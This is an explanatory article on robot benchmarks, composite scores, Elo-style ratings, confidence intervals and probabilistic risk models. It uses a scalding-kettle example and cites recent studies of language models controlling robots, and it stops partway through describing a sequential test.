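# Benchmarks and quantitative risk models for robots and other intelligent systems

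## Background: test scores and risk estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them, used to compare robots, automated vehicles and other intelligent systems. The result is a score, most often a success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the system reached the goal. A quantitative risk model describes how a system could injure people or damage property, and gives a probability for each step leading to the harm. It produces an estimate of how often harm will occur and how bad it will be. Engineers, buyers and regulators use both scores and risk estimates to decide whether to put a machine to work, and can easily mistake one for the other.

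*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time, which is a considerable feat of engineering. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them are mistakes. Those mistakes could cost money in a factory or kill people in a hospital.

A 99% score doesn't show which of the robot's hundred daily mistakes would hurt someone. The robot may set a cup down two centimetres off its mark every time, or one of the hundred mistakes may be letting go of the cup over a patient's lap. If one mistake in a million injures a person, a hospital where the robot makes 36,500 mistakes a year should expect an injury about every 27 years. If one in ten thousand does, it should expect three or four injuries a year. The robot scores 99% in both cases because the test didn't measure the fraction of mistakes that cause injury. Both estimates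 also assume that the robot errs as often on the ward as it did in the test.

### Robots and the programs that drive them

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot as a physical body together with the sensing, models, control and computing it needs for physical interaction. Most working robots are single-purpose industrial machines, of which there are about 5 million according to Rachman and colleagues. They repeat tasks such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. An engineer typically programs such a machine's movements in advance, and another engineer can read the program and predict where the machine will move next.

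Newer robots run on a learned policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of the action Aₜ given the observation oₜ at time t. The observation combines the camera images, the written instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints. The action is usually a sequence of several future motions. The mapping from observation to action is learned rather than written by hand. Training adjusts the policy's internal parameters until its output fits recorded examples. Recent models mostly have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The well-known policy π₀ was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which people produced by steering robots remotely.

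That policy is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further to output robot motions. The term originated with RT-2, and VLAs now include commercial systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as the company's most capable VLA.

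Since 2026, the general-purpose language models that people use for writing and coding have become an unexpected alternative to VLAs for controlling robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robotics contest entry built around a VLA, with 14 tasks handed to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because Astra could solve some tasks that the VLA could not. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the VLA. The language model chooses every motion target, ordinary software converts the target into joint commands, and nobody retrains the model for the robot. Astra reached the goal in 472 of 2,100 simulated trials (22.48%), where a trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state. It scored higher than all 40 public policies on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 0.88% of trials with the same software.

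These figures go out of date quickly. By November, language models held first and second place among all the robot policies that Playground ranks (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026).

Astra had the best average score on the leaderboard, but Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing it on real robots because it repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable motions. Some of these motions damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. The researchers treat the available trials as a selective sample, so the results cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

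Simulation can also hide how slow a model is. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra steer a simulated robot through 30 seconds of locomotion. This took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours. The simulator paused the physics during each call, which is impossible with a physical robot.

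### From a spilled kettle to a risk

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test similar to having a household robot pour hot drinks. A simulated humanoid has to pour water from a kettle through a coffee dripper into a vessel, and it succeeds if at least 150 ml goes through the dripper and at most 5% spills. When the same robot waters plants, it may spill up to 20%. These rules are sensible for a test of skill, but they limit only how much water the robot spills, and where the water lands also matters to a person standing in the kitchen.

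In a real kitchen the water is close to boiling, so the full kettle is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, even when the flat is empty. *Harm* is injury or damage that occurs, such as a scalded hand or a ruined laptop. *Exposure* is how often, or for how long, people or property are where a hazard can reach them. It is much higher for a family whose toddler likes to stand at the counter than for a man who lives alone and has the robot fill a flask before he gets up. *Severity* is how bad the harm is if it occurs. Half a litre spilled over a small child is more severe than a few drops on an adult's sleeve, because the child needs an ambulance. *Risk* combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be.

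Some invented figures show how these terms are connected. The robot pours four times a day, or 1,460 times a year. It spills water once in 100 pours, or about 15 times a year. An adult is within range during one pour in five, so about three spills a year happen near someone. If one in ten of those reaches bare skin, the household should expect roughly 0.3 scalds a year, or one every three or four years.

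If the same robot works for the family with the toddler, who is at the counter for four pours in five, it still pours cleanly 99% of the time, but the expected number of scalds is four times as high, at more than one a year. Hot water also injures a small child far worse than it injures an adult. The estimate of scalds is probably still too low, because the multiplication treats spills and bystanders as unrelated, and a toddler can cause a spill by pulling at things.

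The family can reduce the risk without changing the robot's policy or its success rate. They can set the kettle to stop well short of boiling, which lowers the severity, or put a gate across the kitchen door, which lowers the exposure. Conversely, a developer who raises the success rate from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of spills, but may not prevent any of the most harmful ones if the remaining failures are the violent ones.

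Gao and colleagues describe safety as keeping risks within stated limits, both while the robot learns and while it operates. By that definition, calling this robot safe means nothing until someone states a limit, and 0.3 scalds a year may be within one family's limit and far above another's.

### Two traditions of measurement

For the most part, the methods for scoring intelligent machines and for estimating the risk of complex ones came from different people working on different problems.

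Much of the organised work on scoring developed around the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. In August 2000 it held the first of a series of workshops called Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS). NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* lists the meeting's questions as how to measure performance, how to evaluate intelligence, and how to relate the two. The sponsors included NASA and the defence research agency DARPA, and the series looked for applications in industry, homeland security and the military. *Performance Evaluation and Benchmarking of Robotic and Automation Systems* (Madhavan, Messina and Del Pobil, 2010) reports that by 2009 the subject had its own technical committee within the IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

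*Performance Evaluation and Benchmarking of Intelligent Systems*, a book published the same year, collected much of this work. In the preface, its editors, Madhavan, Messina and Tunstel, complain that there was no accepted standard for measuring intelligent systems against users' requirements and no consensus on how to evaluate them objectively. Without repeatable tests, researchers could not compare their systems or build on one another's results. The complaint is mainly about comparison, and a modern robot leaderboard, with 50 trials on each of 42 fixed tasks, largely addresses it. It is harder to establish whether the leaderboard measures anything users require, which the editors had also asked for.

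Probabilistic risk assessment came out of nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers could not stage repeated accidents, such as reactor meltdowns, to measure how often they would cause serious harm. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how severe the consequences would be and how likely they are. They calculate the likelihood from the known or estimated failure rates of individual parts. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and traces back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. A US study of reactor safety applied these methods to whole power plants in 1975.

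A success rate is the share of trials that succeed under the conditions of the test. A risk estimate is usually the frequency of a consequence of a given size, per year, flight or mile, and it can be extremely small. In 2003, for example, Japan's nuclear regulator set a goal of keeping an individual's risk of death below one in a million per year. No one can confirm such a low figure by observation. The estimate depends on the analyst's list of what can go wrong and on assumptions about how rare the rare events are, and it is very sensitive to both.

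The reactor analyst also takes for granted that a plant has drawings and that each pump and valve has a stated function. The analyst can usually say what it means for a part to fail and what the failure leads to.

### Why learned robots need both

For a long time, robot safety could rest on similar foundations. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, Robey recalls that it was often enough for a robot to shut down when it hit a predefined limit, because engineers could anticipate most risks. Hsu (2026) similarly writes in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing safety frameworks were designed for deterministic machines in controlled environments. A typical example is the robot arm in a car factory, which follows a fixed program behind a fence that keeps people away.

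Engineers can inspect all of a learned policy's parameters, but they cannot tell from them what the robot will do with a glass teapot it has never seen. Gao and colleagues observe that recognising a new cup does not establish how to grip it, and that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. Engineers also cannot safely infer one ability from another. Zhang and colleagues report that on the leaderboard Astra topped, it succeeded in 4% of its attempts to pour liquid into a cup, while the best dedicated policy succeeded in 42%. An analyst who wants to estimate the probability that a robot will spill therefore needs trials of that robot on that task, or on something close to it.

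The trials also have to cover the whole machine. Anthropic found in mid-2026 that how well language models could control robots depended heavily on how the experimenters connected the two. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Later models do better, but a score still applies to the combination of model, interface and robot that was tested, so changing the interface creates a new system that needs its own test.

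Robots are also moving out of fenced cells. Rachman and colleagues put shipments of humanoid robots at approximately 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 in 2026. Many of the intended workplaces are hospitals, care homes and kitchens, where exposure depends on what residents, visitors and children are doing. According to Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), standards have been slow to catch up. A fence keeps exposure close to zero, so an engineer needs only a crude estimate of the other risk factors. Without one, engineers need a risk model to estimate who will be near the robot, how often, and what it could do to them.

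Experiments from December 2026 illustrate how test scores and risk estimates depend on each other. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations, first in writing and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but in the simulation they often failed to understand their surroundings. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, a failure that its written answers would not have revealed.

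The experimenters designed the scenes to bring out failures and say that the results do not reflect real-world rates, so the results do not mean that three in ten toddlers will be handed a knife. To estimate the risk from the 30 runs, an analyst would need to know how many homes have both a toddler and such a robot, how often a knife is within the robot's reach when the child wants something, how often an adult steps in, and how badly the child is cut when nobody does.

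## What makes a test a benchmark

A benchmark has four parts. The *tasks* are what the robot has to do, such as putting a plate on a stove. The *protocol* specifies how to run them, including the robot, the starting positions, the number of trials and any help the system may have. The *metric* turns the trial results into a number. The *reference for comparison* is usually the scores of other systems on the same tasks.

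*Robot Performance Evaluation for Engineering Applications* (2026), a review of about 900 publications, uses slightly different categories: task, environment, system and metric. Its "system" includes the gripper, fixtures and measuring equipment as well as the robot. In the earlier four-part definition, these all belong to the protocol, so a laboratory that changes the gripper is running a different test, even if the tasks have the same names.

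A demonstration has a task but usually no protocol. The developer decides when to film and which take to show, and viewers see one success but not how many attempts it took. Qiao Bo, who convenes an international study group on legged robots, complains in Economic Daily's *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026) that each company tested in its own way and their data didn't match, so people judged robots by feel and by watching videos.

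A competition has rules and a winner, but it compares only the entrants, on one occasion. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), the robot Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in 8.64 seconds. That time comes from a single race, whereas a benchmark would call for repeated runs and would let developers who missed the Games take the same test later.

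A certification test has a pass mark. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, contain numbers that could serve as pass marks. Beijing Daily lists a 90% success rate at grasping rigid objects with one arm, 85% for fragile or deformable ones, and a top walking speed of at least 1 metre per second on flat ground. Robots with success rates of 91% and 99% on rigid objects would both pass, but a benchmark would show the difference between them. The standards also advise a safety limit of 0.5 metres per second near people, which is half the speed a robot must be able to reach on flat ground.

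### Measuring the machine

Engineers test industrial robot arms with ISO 9283, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1998). It covers more than a dozen characteristics, including overshoot, drift and how far a load displaces the arm. The best known is repeatability, which is how tightly the arm's positions cluster when it returns repeatedly to the same point.

The arm visits five points on a sloping plane inside an imaginary cube in its workspace, and repeats the cycle 30 times. For each point, the tester averages the positions the arm reached to find the centre of the cluster, then measures the distance lⱼ from each visit to that centre. With l̄ as the mean of those distances and n as the number of visits, the formula in Hexagon's *ISO9283 Basics* is:

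RP = l̄ + 3 × √( Σ(lⱼ − l̄)² / (n − 1) )

Repeatability is the mean distance from the centre plus three standard deviations. As a simplified example, suppose an arm makes only five visits, which land 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 mm from the centre. The mean is 0.02 mm and the standard deviation is about 0.007 mm, so the repeatability is 0.02 + 3 × 0.007, or about 0.04 mm.

The centre of the cluster may still lie half a millimetre from the programmed point. The arm's *accuracy* is then 0.5 mm, about twelve times worse than its repeatability. Because the error is the same every time, it hardly matters to a factory that teaches the arm its positions by guiding it to each one, but it matters a good deal if the coordinates come from a drawing or a camera.

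Manufacturers' repeatability figures can be trustworthy. In Robohub's *Measuring position repeatability of industrial robots*, testers measured a mean of 0.020 mm on an LR Mate 200iC arm, exactly as its maker specified, although they didn't place their test points as ISO requires. But ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for one of its arms warns that results vary with the arm's position, speed, configuration and load. Repeatability is also a property of the hardware alone, so an arm with excellent repeatability can still reach for the wrong cup every time.

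NIST's *Performance Assessment Framework for Robotic Systems* proposes measuring a factory assembly robot's perception, mobility, dexterity and safety separately, then combining the results into a model of how well the complete robot will assemble things. NIST calls this technically hard because these components interact in complex ways that nobody has modelled.

Another approach is to standardise the ground the robot crosses. For robots that search collapsed buildings, NIST and the standards body ASTM International developed test courses with ramps, stairs and stepfields (beds of wooden posts cut to different heights). Any laboratory that can cut timber can build much the same stepfield. For legged robots, Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* describes a proposed test of disturbance rejection, the ability to keep going when pushed.

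ISO 18646-5, the first international standard for how legged robots move, followed in July 2026. Li (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports for China's state broadcaster that it covers stairs, slopes and obstacles, and also assesses perception and decision-making. ISO (2026) lists only locomotion in the scope of the 18-page document. In the final draft's scope, on its website, ISO adds that the document does not specify which kinds of performance to test on a given type of robot.

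By that wording, the standard provides tests from which benchmarks can be made. Two laboratories can both follow it but choose different tests and publish results that can't be compared, so someone still has to specify which tests to use. Economic Daily reports that the Humanoid Robot Games adopted the standard's methods as scoring rules and that a Chinese certification scheme uses its measures.

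ISO also states that the document is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements". ISO (2021) attached a similar warning to an earlier part of the series and referred readers to separate safety standards. A risk analyst can still use the measurements. BSI's *BS ISO 18646-1:2016* (2016) lists a test of how the robot stops among the contents of the part on wheeled robots. To estimate the risk of a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, the analyst needs to know its stopping distance as well as people's exposure to it.

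### Simulated tasks

Most comparisons of learned policies take place in simulation, where a laboratory can run thousands of trials without resetting a table or repairing an arm. LIBERO, released in 2023, has 40 tasks for one simulated arm, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which each policy gets 50 trials per task from fixed starting states. Each task's goal is a list of conditions that software can check. If the arm puts the bowl in the drawer but knocks a mug off the counter on the way, the trial still counts as a success unless one of the conditions covers the mug.

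Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark released in July 2026. It uses two robot arms and sorts its tasks by whether they test precision, memory, generalisation, long sequences of steps, or open-ended instructions. It also gives failed trials partial credit for progress, which raises its average from 10.2% to 14.3% across all the trials that Yang and colleagues collected. Readers therefore need to know whether the score a developer quotes includes partial credit.

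Small details of the protocol can change a simulated score by more than the gap between competing policies. The policy π₀ succeeds in 71.2% of LIBERO trials if it replans after every five actions, and in 65.9% if it replans after every 50. When a new version of the simulator changed the starting scene of one task, π₀'s successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50. NVIDIA reported a score of 67.8% for its GR00T N1.5 on four tasks from another suite, SimplerEnv, but other researchers got 61.9%, and Yang and colleagues got 54.2%.

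Language models add a further complication because a developer can put hints in the prompt. In November 2026, RoboDojo's organisers published rules for language-model entries. They now put an asterisk on entries that break these rules, for instance by supplying a guide to solving the particular task, and leave those entries out of the ranking.

### Blind comparisons on real robots

Two laboratories can't easily reproduce the same kitchen, down to the lighting and the scratches on the table. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and surroundings, though they all use the same model of robot arm. When an evaluator requests two policies, a central server picks them at random and doesn't reveal which they are. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, runs one policy, puts everything back as closely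 as possible and runs the other. They then give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why.

RoboArena has a fixed procedure for generating tasks rather than a fixed set of tasks, which makes it much harder for a developer to train for the test. But nobody can rerun last month's benchmark on a new policy; they can only add the policy to the pool and collect more comparisons.

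The usual way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If policy A's ability is one unit above policy B's, evaluators should prefer A in 73% of comparisons. If B is also one unit above C, they should prefer A to C in 88%, even if the data include no direct comparison of A and C. Software searches for the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences, then ranks the policies by ability.

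The model assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions, which is untrue when evaluators choose the tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds in 10% of attempts at a very hard task and policy B in 5%. A alone succeeds in 9.5% of pairs and B alone in 4.5%, so the evaluator usually watches two failures and learns little. On a moderate task, with success rates of 70% and 40%, the figures are 42% and 12%. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a set of hidden task types, each with its own difficulty, and allow a policy to be better at some types than others. They estimate all of this from the preferences alone.

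In the 2025 study, evaluators made 612 paired comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, the researchers computed a reference ranking from 4,284 attempts, testing every policy on every task. With the same number of runs, the crowd-sourced ranking came closer to the reference ranking than conventional testing at a single site did. This supports the method for one type of arm, but Yang and colleagues note that on a newer platform with more than a hundred sites, rankings agree only weakly from one robot body to another.

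RoboArena lets evaluators decide what makes one run better than another. One evaluator may prefer the policy that finished sooner, while another may prefer the policy that didn't bang the cup on the table. Both preferences enter the ranking as the same kind of vote. Evaluators may mention the banging in their written explanations, but the ranking doesn't use those.

### What an average hides

A *composite score* combines the results of many tasks into one number, usually a weighted average, and the weights can determine which system ranks first. For example, a suite might have three walking tasks and one in which the robot carries a hot drink. Robot A scores 90% on each walking task and 10% on the drink, for an average of 70%. Robot B scores 60% on each walking task and 90% on the drink, for an average of 67.5%. A ranks first, although it fails nine times in ten at the task a care home might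 need it for. Because the suite has three walking tasks, the average gives walking three times the weight of carrying, even if nobody chose that weighting explicitly. If walking and carrying counted equally, B would win by 75% to 50%.

Anthropic's Embody suite is a real example of a benchmark. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) used it to test how well language models control robots, from a toy pendulum to a humanoid. The composite score is a normalised average over every robot body and task except the navigation tasks in which a model steers a ready-made walking controller. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 lowest, at 0.115.

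Mythos Preview got the top score, but the score alone doesn't reveal where it did badly. Like every other model, it never got the humanoid up from the floor. It also did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at supervising a VLA on familiar kitchen tasks, because it overruled the VLA too often.

The navigation tasks have their own composite score, which barely changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Berman and colleagues call this plateau an artefact of averaging. From Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the score for correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points, while the score for getting round invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. Glass doors are the office equivalent of invisible walls. In a test on a physical robot dog, another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the glass until the experimenters stopped it. Someone choosing a model for a building with many glass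 doors would want the invisible-wall score and could reasonably ignore the composite.

### One scale for 44 policies

Composite scores work only for systems that were run on the same tests, and robot policies often weren't. Yang and colleagues put 44 policies on a common scale, using 395,092 trials from four simulated benchmarks (LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo) with 212 test cases in total. Each test case is a task under given conditions. The benchmarks can be compared with one another because 25 of the policies ran on at least two of them.

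The scale is the Elo scale familiar from chess, with tasks in the place of opponents. If P is a policy's expected score on a task, its odds of success are:

P / (1 − P) = 10^((μ + γ − β) / 400)

Here μ is the policy's general capability, β is the difficulty of the task, and γ is an adjustment for policies that do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark. Without this adjustment, a policy whose capability equals the task's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

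The top policy in the fit, X Square Robot's WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, has a rating of 2078, and Google's RT-1, from 2022, has 1578. The 500-point gap gives an odds ratio of 10^(500/400), or about 18, so on a task where RT-1 would score 50%, WALL-OSS would score about 95%. Yang and colleagues therefore call the newer policy 18 times as capable, but the 18 is a ratio of odds, and doubling the odds raises a 50% score to 67% but a 90% score only to 95%.

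The scale was tested by hiding all of one policy's results on one benchmark, refitting the model and predicting the missing average. Across 61 such cases, the prediction was off by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for guessing that the policy would do as well as the other policies on the same tasks. A simpler model that used only benchmark averages did slightly better, with an average error of 6.4 points, so the detailed model's main advantage is that it estimates the difficulty of each task.

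The links between one-armed and two-armed benchmarks are weak. Predicting RoboTwin 2.0 results from LIBERO alone gave an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 from guessing the average. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with a version trained specifically for LIBERO, succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials but ranks 38th of 44 overall. RT-1 ran only on a one-armed benchmark and WALL-OSS only on a two-armed one, so the factor of 18 depends on the weakest links in the scale. Rankings among policies that ran on RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0 are more reliable, because results on those two benchmarks predict each other well.

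Six of the top eight policies are *world-action models*, which predict both how the scene will change and what to do. All six came out in September or October 2026. GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth, and GPT-5.5 ranks 39th. The confidence intervals of the top three overlap, so their order is uncertain. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, against 42% for WALL-OSS. Yang and colleagues left Claude Fable 5.2 out of the fit because its results for individual tasks were not available.

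### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Yang and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the best policy has an expected score of at least 50% on at least 90% of the tasks. The table shows how long each benchmark lasted and the share of its tasks on which the best policy in the fit had reached 50% by November 2026.

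| Benchmark | Released | Months to saturation | Tasks at 50% or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | at most 12 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | May 2024 | 7 | 100% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | May 2024 | 21 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, fixed scenes | June 2025 | 0 | 100% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 | 96% |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | not yet | 44% |

The benchmarks that were hard at release lasted between 7 and 21 months. Randomising the scene makes a benchmark last longer. On RoboTwin 2.0, a policy that completes a task half the time typically completes it 8% of the time when the scene is randomised.

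If the best policies keep improving as fast as they have since June 2026, RoboDojo will saturate around September 2027. That pace is estimated from only eight record-setting policies over about four months, and at the slower pace seen on RoboTwin 2.0, RoboDojo would saturate in 2029. But the forecast starts from WALL-OSS, and Fable 5.2 already has a much higher average, so saturation may well come before September 2027.

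By this definition, a robot can saturate a benchmark while failing half of its attempts at every task. The definition is good enough for a researcher deciding when to build a harder test, but a robot that dropped half the plates it handled would be too unreliable for a household.

### Why a rating is not a safety level

Yang and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the average rating of seven reference policies to 1500. Adding 1,000 points to the rating of every policy and every task would not change any prediction. So no rating marks the point at which a robot becomes fit to work near people, whereas a limit on injuries per year might.

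A rating gives an expected score once someone picks a task, but that score measures only progress towards the goal. WALL-OSS scores 52% at pouring balls into a vase, but like any success rate, that figure doesn't show how many of its failures leave the vase standing. GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth even though unsafe motions cut short its tests on real robots.

Partial credit can favour the more dangerous failure. In SimplerEnv's can-lifting task, a policy earns half a point for grasping the can without lifting it and nothing for failing to grasp it. This is reasonable as a measure of skill, since grasping is half the task. But if the can were a full glass, a robot that gripped the glass and then dropped it would score higher than one that never touched it.

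## Success rates and how many trials they need

A robot that puts a plate on a stove in 7 of 10 trials has a measured success rate of 70%. In another ten trials, it might succeed five times or nine, because the lighting, the grip and often the policy's own output vary from run to run. The 70% is an estimate of an unknown probability p, the share of trials that would succeed if they continued forever under the same conditions.

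If every trial succeeds with the same probability and no trial affects another, the number of successes follows the *binomial model*. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

By this formula, a robot with a true success rate of p = 50% succeeds at least seven times in 17% of ten-trial experiments. So 7 successes out of 10 is weak evidence that a robot's true success rate is above 50%.

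A *confidence interval* gives the values of p that are reasonably compatible with a result. Edwin Wilson's version, from 1927, keeps every p for which the measured rate p̂ lies within z standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives the formula in *DynamicManip* (2026), a paper on robots that handle moving objects:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

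For 7 successes in 10 trials, the centre is 64% and the margin is 25 points, so the interval runs from 40% to 89%. For 10 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 72% to 100%, so a robot with a perfect score may still fail more than one time in four. If a laboratory calculated such intervals for many experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true p.

A simpler formula than Wilson's, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly with few trials. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, gives a margin of about 19 points for ten trials at a rate near 90%, which would put the upper end at 109%. Wilson's interval for 9 out of 10 is 60% to 98%. For a perfect score, the simpler formula gives a margin of zero.

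*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands, 89 of which report tests on a real robot. Among the papers that give a number of trials per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15. Nineteen papers do not report how many trials they ran, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for their success rates.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. According to the survey, in the worst case, when the success rate is near 50%, a margin of ±20 percentage points takes 21 trials, ±10 points takes 93, and ±5 points takes 381. An average over many tasks has a smaller margin because it pools their trials, but that is little help to a buyer who needs the robot for one task.

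### Telling 60% from 70%

Comparing two policies is harder, because both rates are uncertain. A researcher who plans a comparison chooses two error rates. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when the policies are equally good. The *power*, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With p₁ and p₂ as the true success rates and p̄ as their average, the number of trials for each policy is:

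n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 60% and 70%, this gives 356 trials per policy, or 712 in all, which would take about 12 hours at one minute each without interruptions. With only 20 trials per policy, the worse policy would score higher in about 20% of experiments, and the two would tie in about 10%. Larger gaps need far fewer trials, and telling 50% from 70% takes 93 per policy.

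Researchers can save some trials by running both policies from the same starting state and comparing the results in pairs. Pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail don't show which is better, so the number of pairs needed depends on how often the policies disagree. If they disagree in 30% of pairs, distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes 57 pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. By the same formula, distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 233 pairs. The 30% is an assumption, because papers don't report how often their policies disagree.

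Two policies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common practice of comparing them by checking for overlap can mislead readers. *DynamicManip* gives intervals of 44% to 63% for a policy trained on 10 demonstrations of catching an object, and 28% to 47% for one trained on 50. The policy trained on fewer demonstrations unexpectedly did better, with 54 successes in 100 trials compared with 37 in 100 for the other. The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant when tested directly (p-value about 0.02).

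### When the binomial model fails

These calculations assume that trials are independent and that p stays the same. In a laboratory, neither is guaranteed.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting states, with five runs from each. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of their runs. Both always succeeded from three of the states and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had by chance started from the easy states more often, it would have looked far better than the other. Repeating a starting state also adds less information than trying a new one. Twenty-five runs from five states show fairly well how a policy handles those five, but five is a small sample of the ways a shirt can lie on a table.

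Some starting states don't test the policy. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated task in which 5 of 200 starting states register as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would score 2.5%. The researchers exclude those five states and report every result out of 195.

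Trials can also share a setup. In *PhAIL* (2026), Arkhangelskiy has a robot arm move several objects from one bin to another in each run, so every pick in a run depends on the same initial arrangement and camera view. If each run has m picks and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then n picks give only about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten picks per run and a correlation of 0.3, 100 picks are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Arkhangelskiy therefore calculates his intervals by resampling whole runs.

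The robot or its surroundings may change between trials. After reorganising their laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies from four of its old starting states. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those states before, but it failed in all 8 new runs. If its success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400. A laboratory that had tested a rival policy only after the reorganisation would have mistaken the effect of the reorganisation for a fault in that policy.

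An operator who knows which policy is the laboratory's own can also influence the results, and may lay out a shirt more neatly for that policy or judge its borderline runs more leniently. Borderline runs are common enough to matter. Three of the researchers in Kress-Gazit's group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

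Making many comparisons produces false differences even if every trial is sound. The 44 policies that Yang and colleagues put on a common scale, for example, form 946 pairs. If all 44 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 47 false differences. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false difference below 5%, but each comparison needs more trials.

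Finally, the interval applies to only one trained copy of a policy. Training involves random choices, so retraining the policy could produce a different success rate. More trials of the first copy cannot show how large that variation is.

### Stopping early

A *fixed-sample test* requires the researcher to choose the number of trials in advance, run them all and test the result once. If the result after 50 trials is nearly significant and the researcher runs ten more and tests again, the extra test raises the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

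A *sequential test* allows for these repeated looks. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure:

1. The researcher fixes the acceptable chance of a false positive, say 5%, and the largest affordable number of trials, say 50 per policy.
2. STEP spreads the 5% evenly over the 50 possible stopping times, which allows 0.1% for each.
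3. Before the robot moves, software calculates how likely each possible pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It marks as many pairs as the risk budget allows as stopping points, favouring those that would rarely occur by luck.
4. The researcher runs one trial of each policy at a time and stops when the counts reach a stopping point. If they never do, the test ends without a decision.

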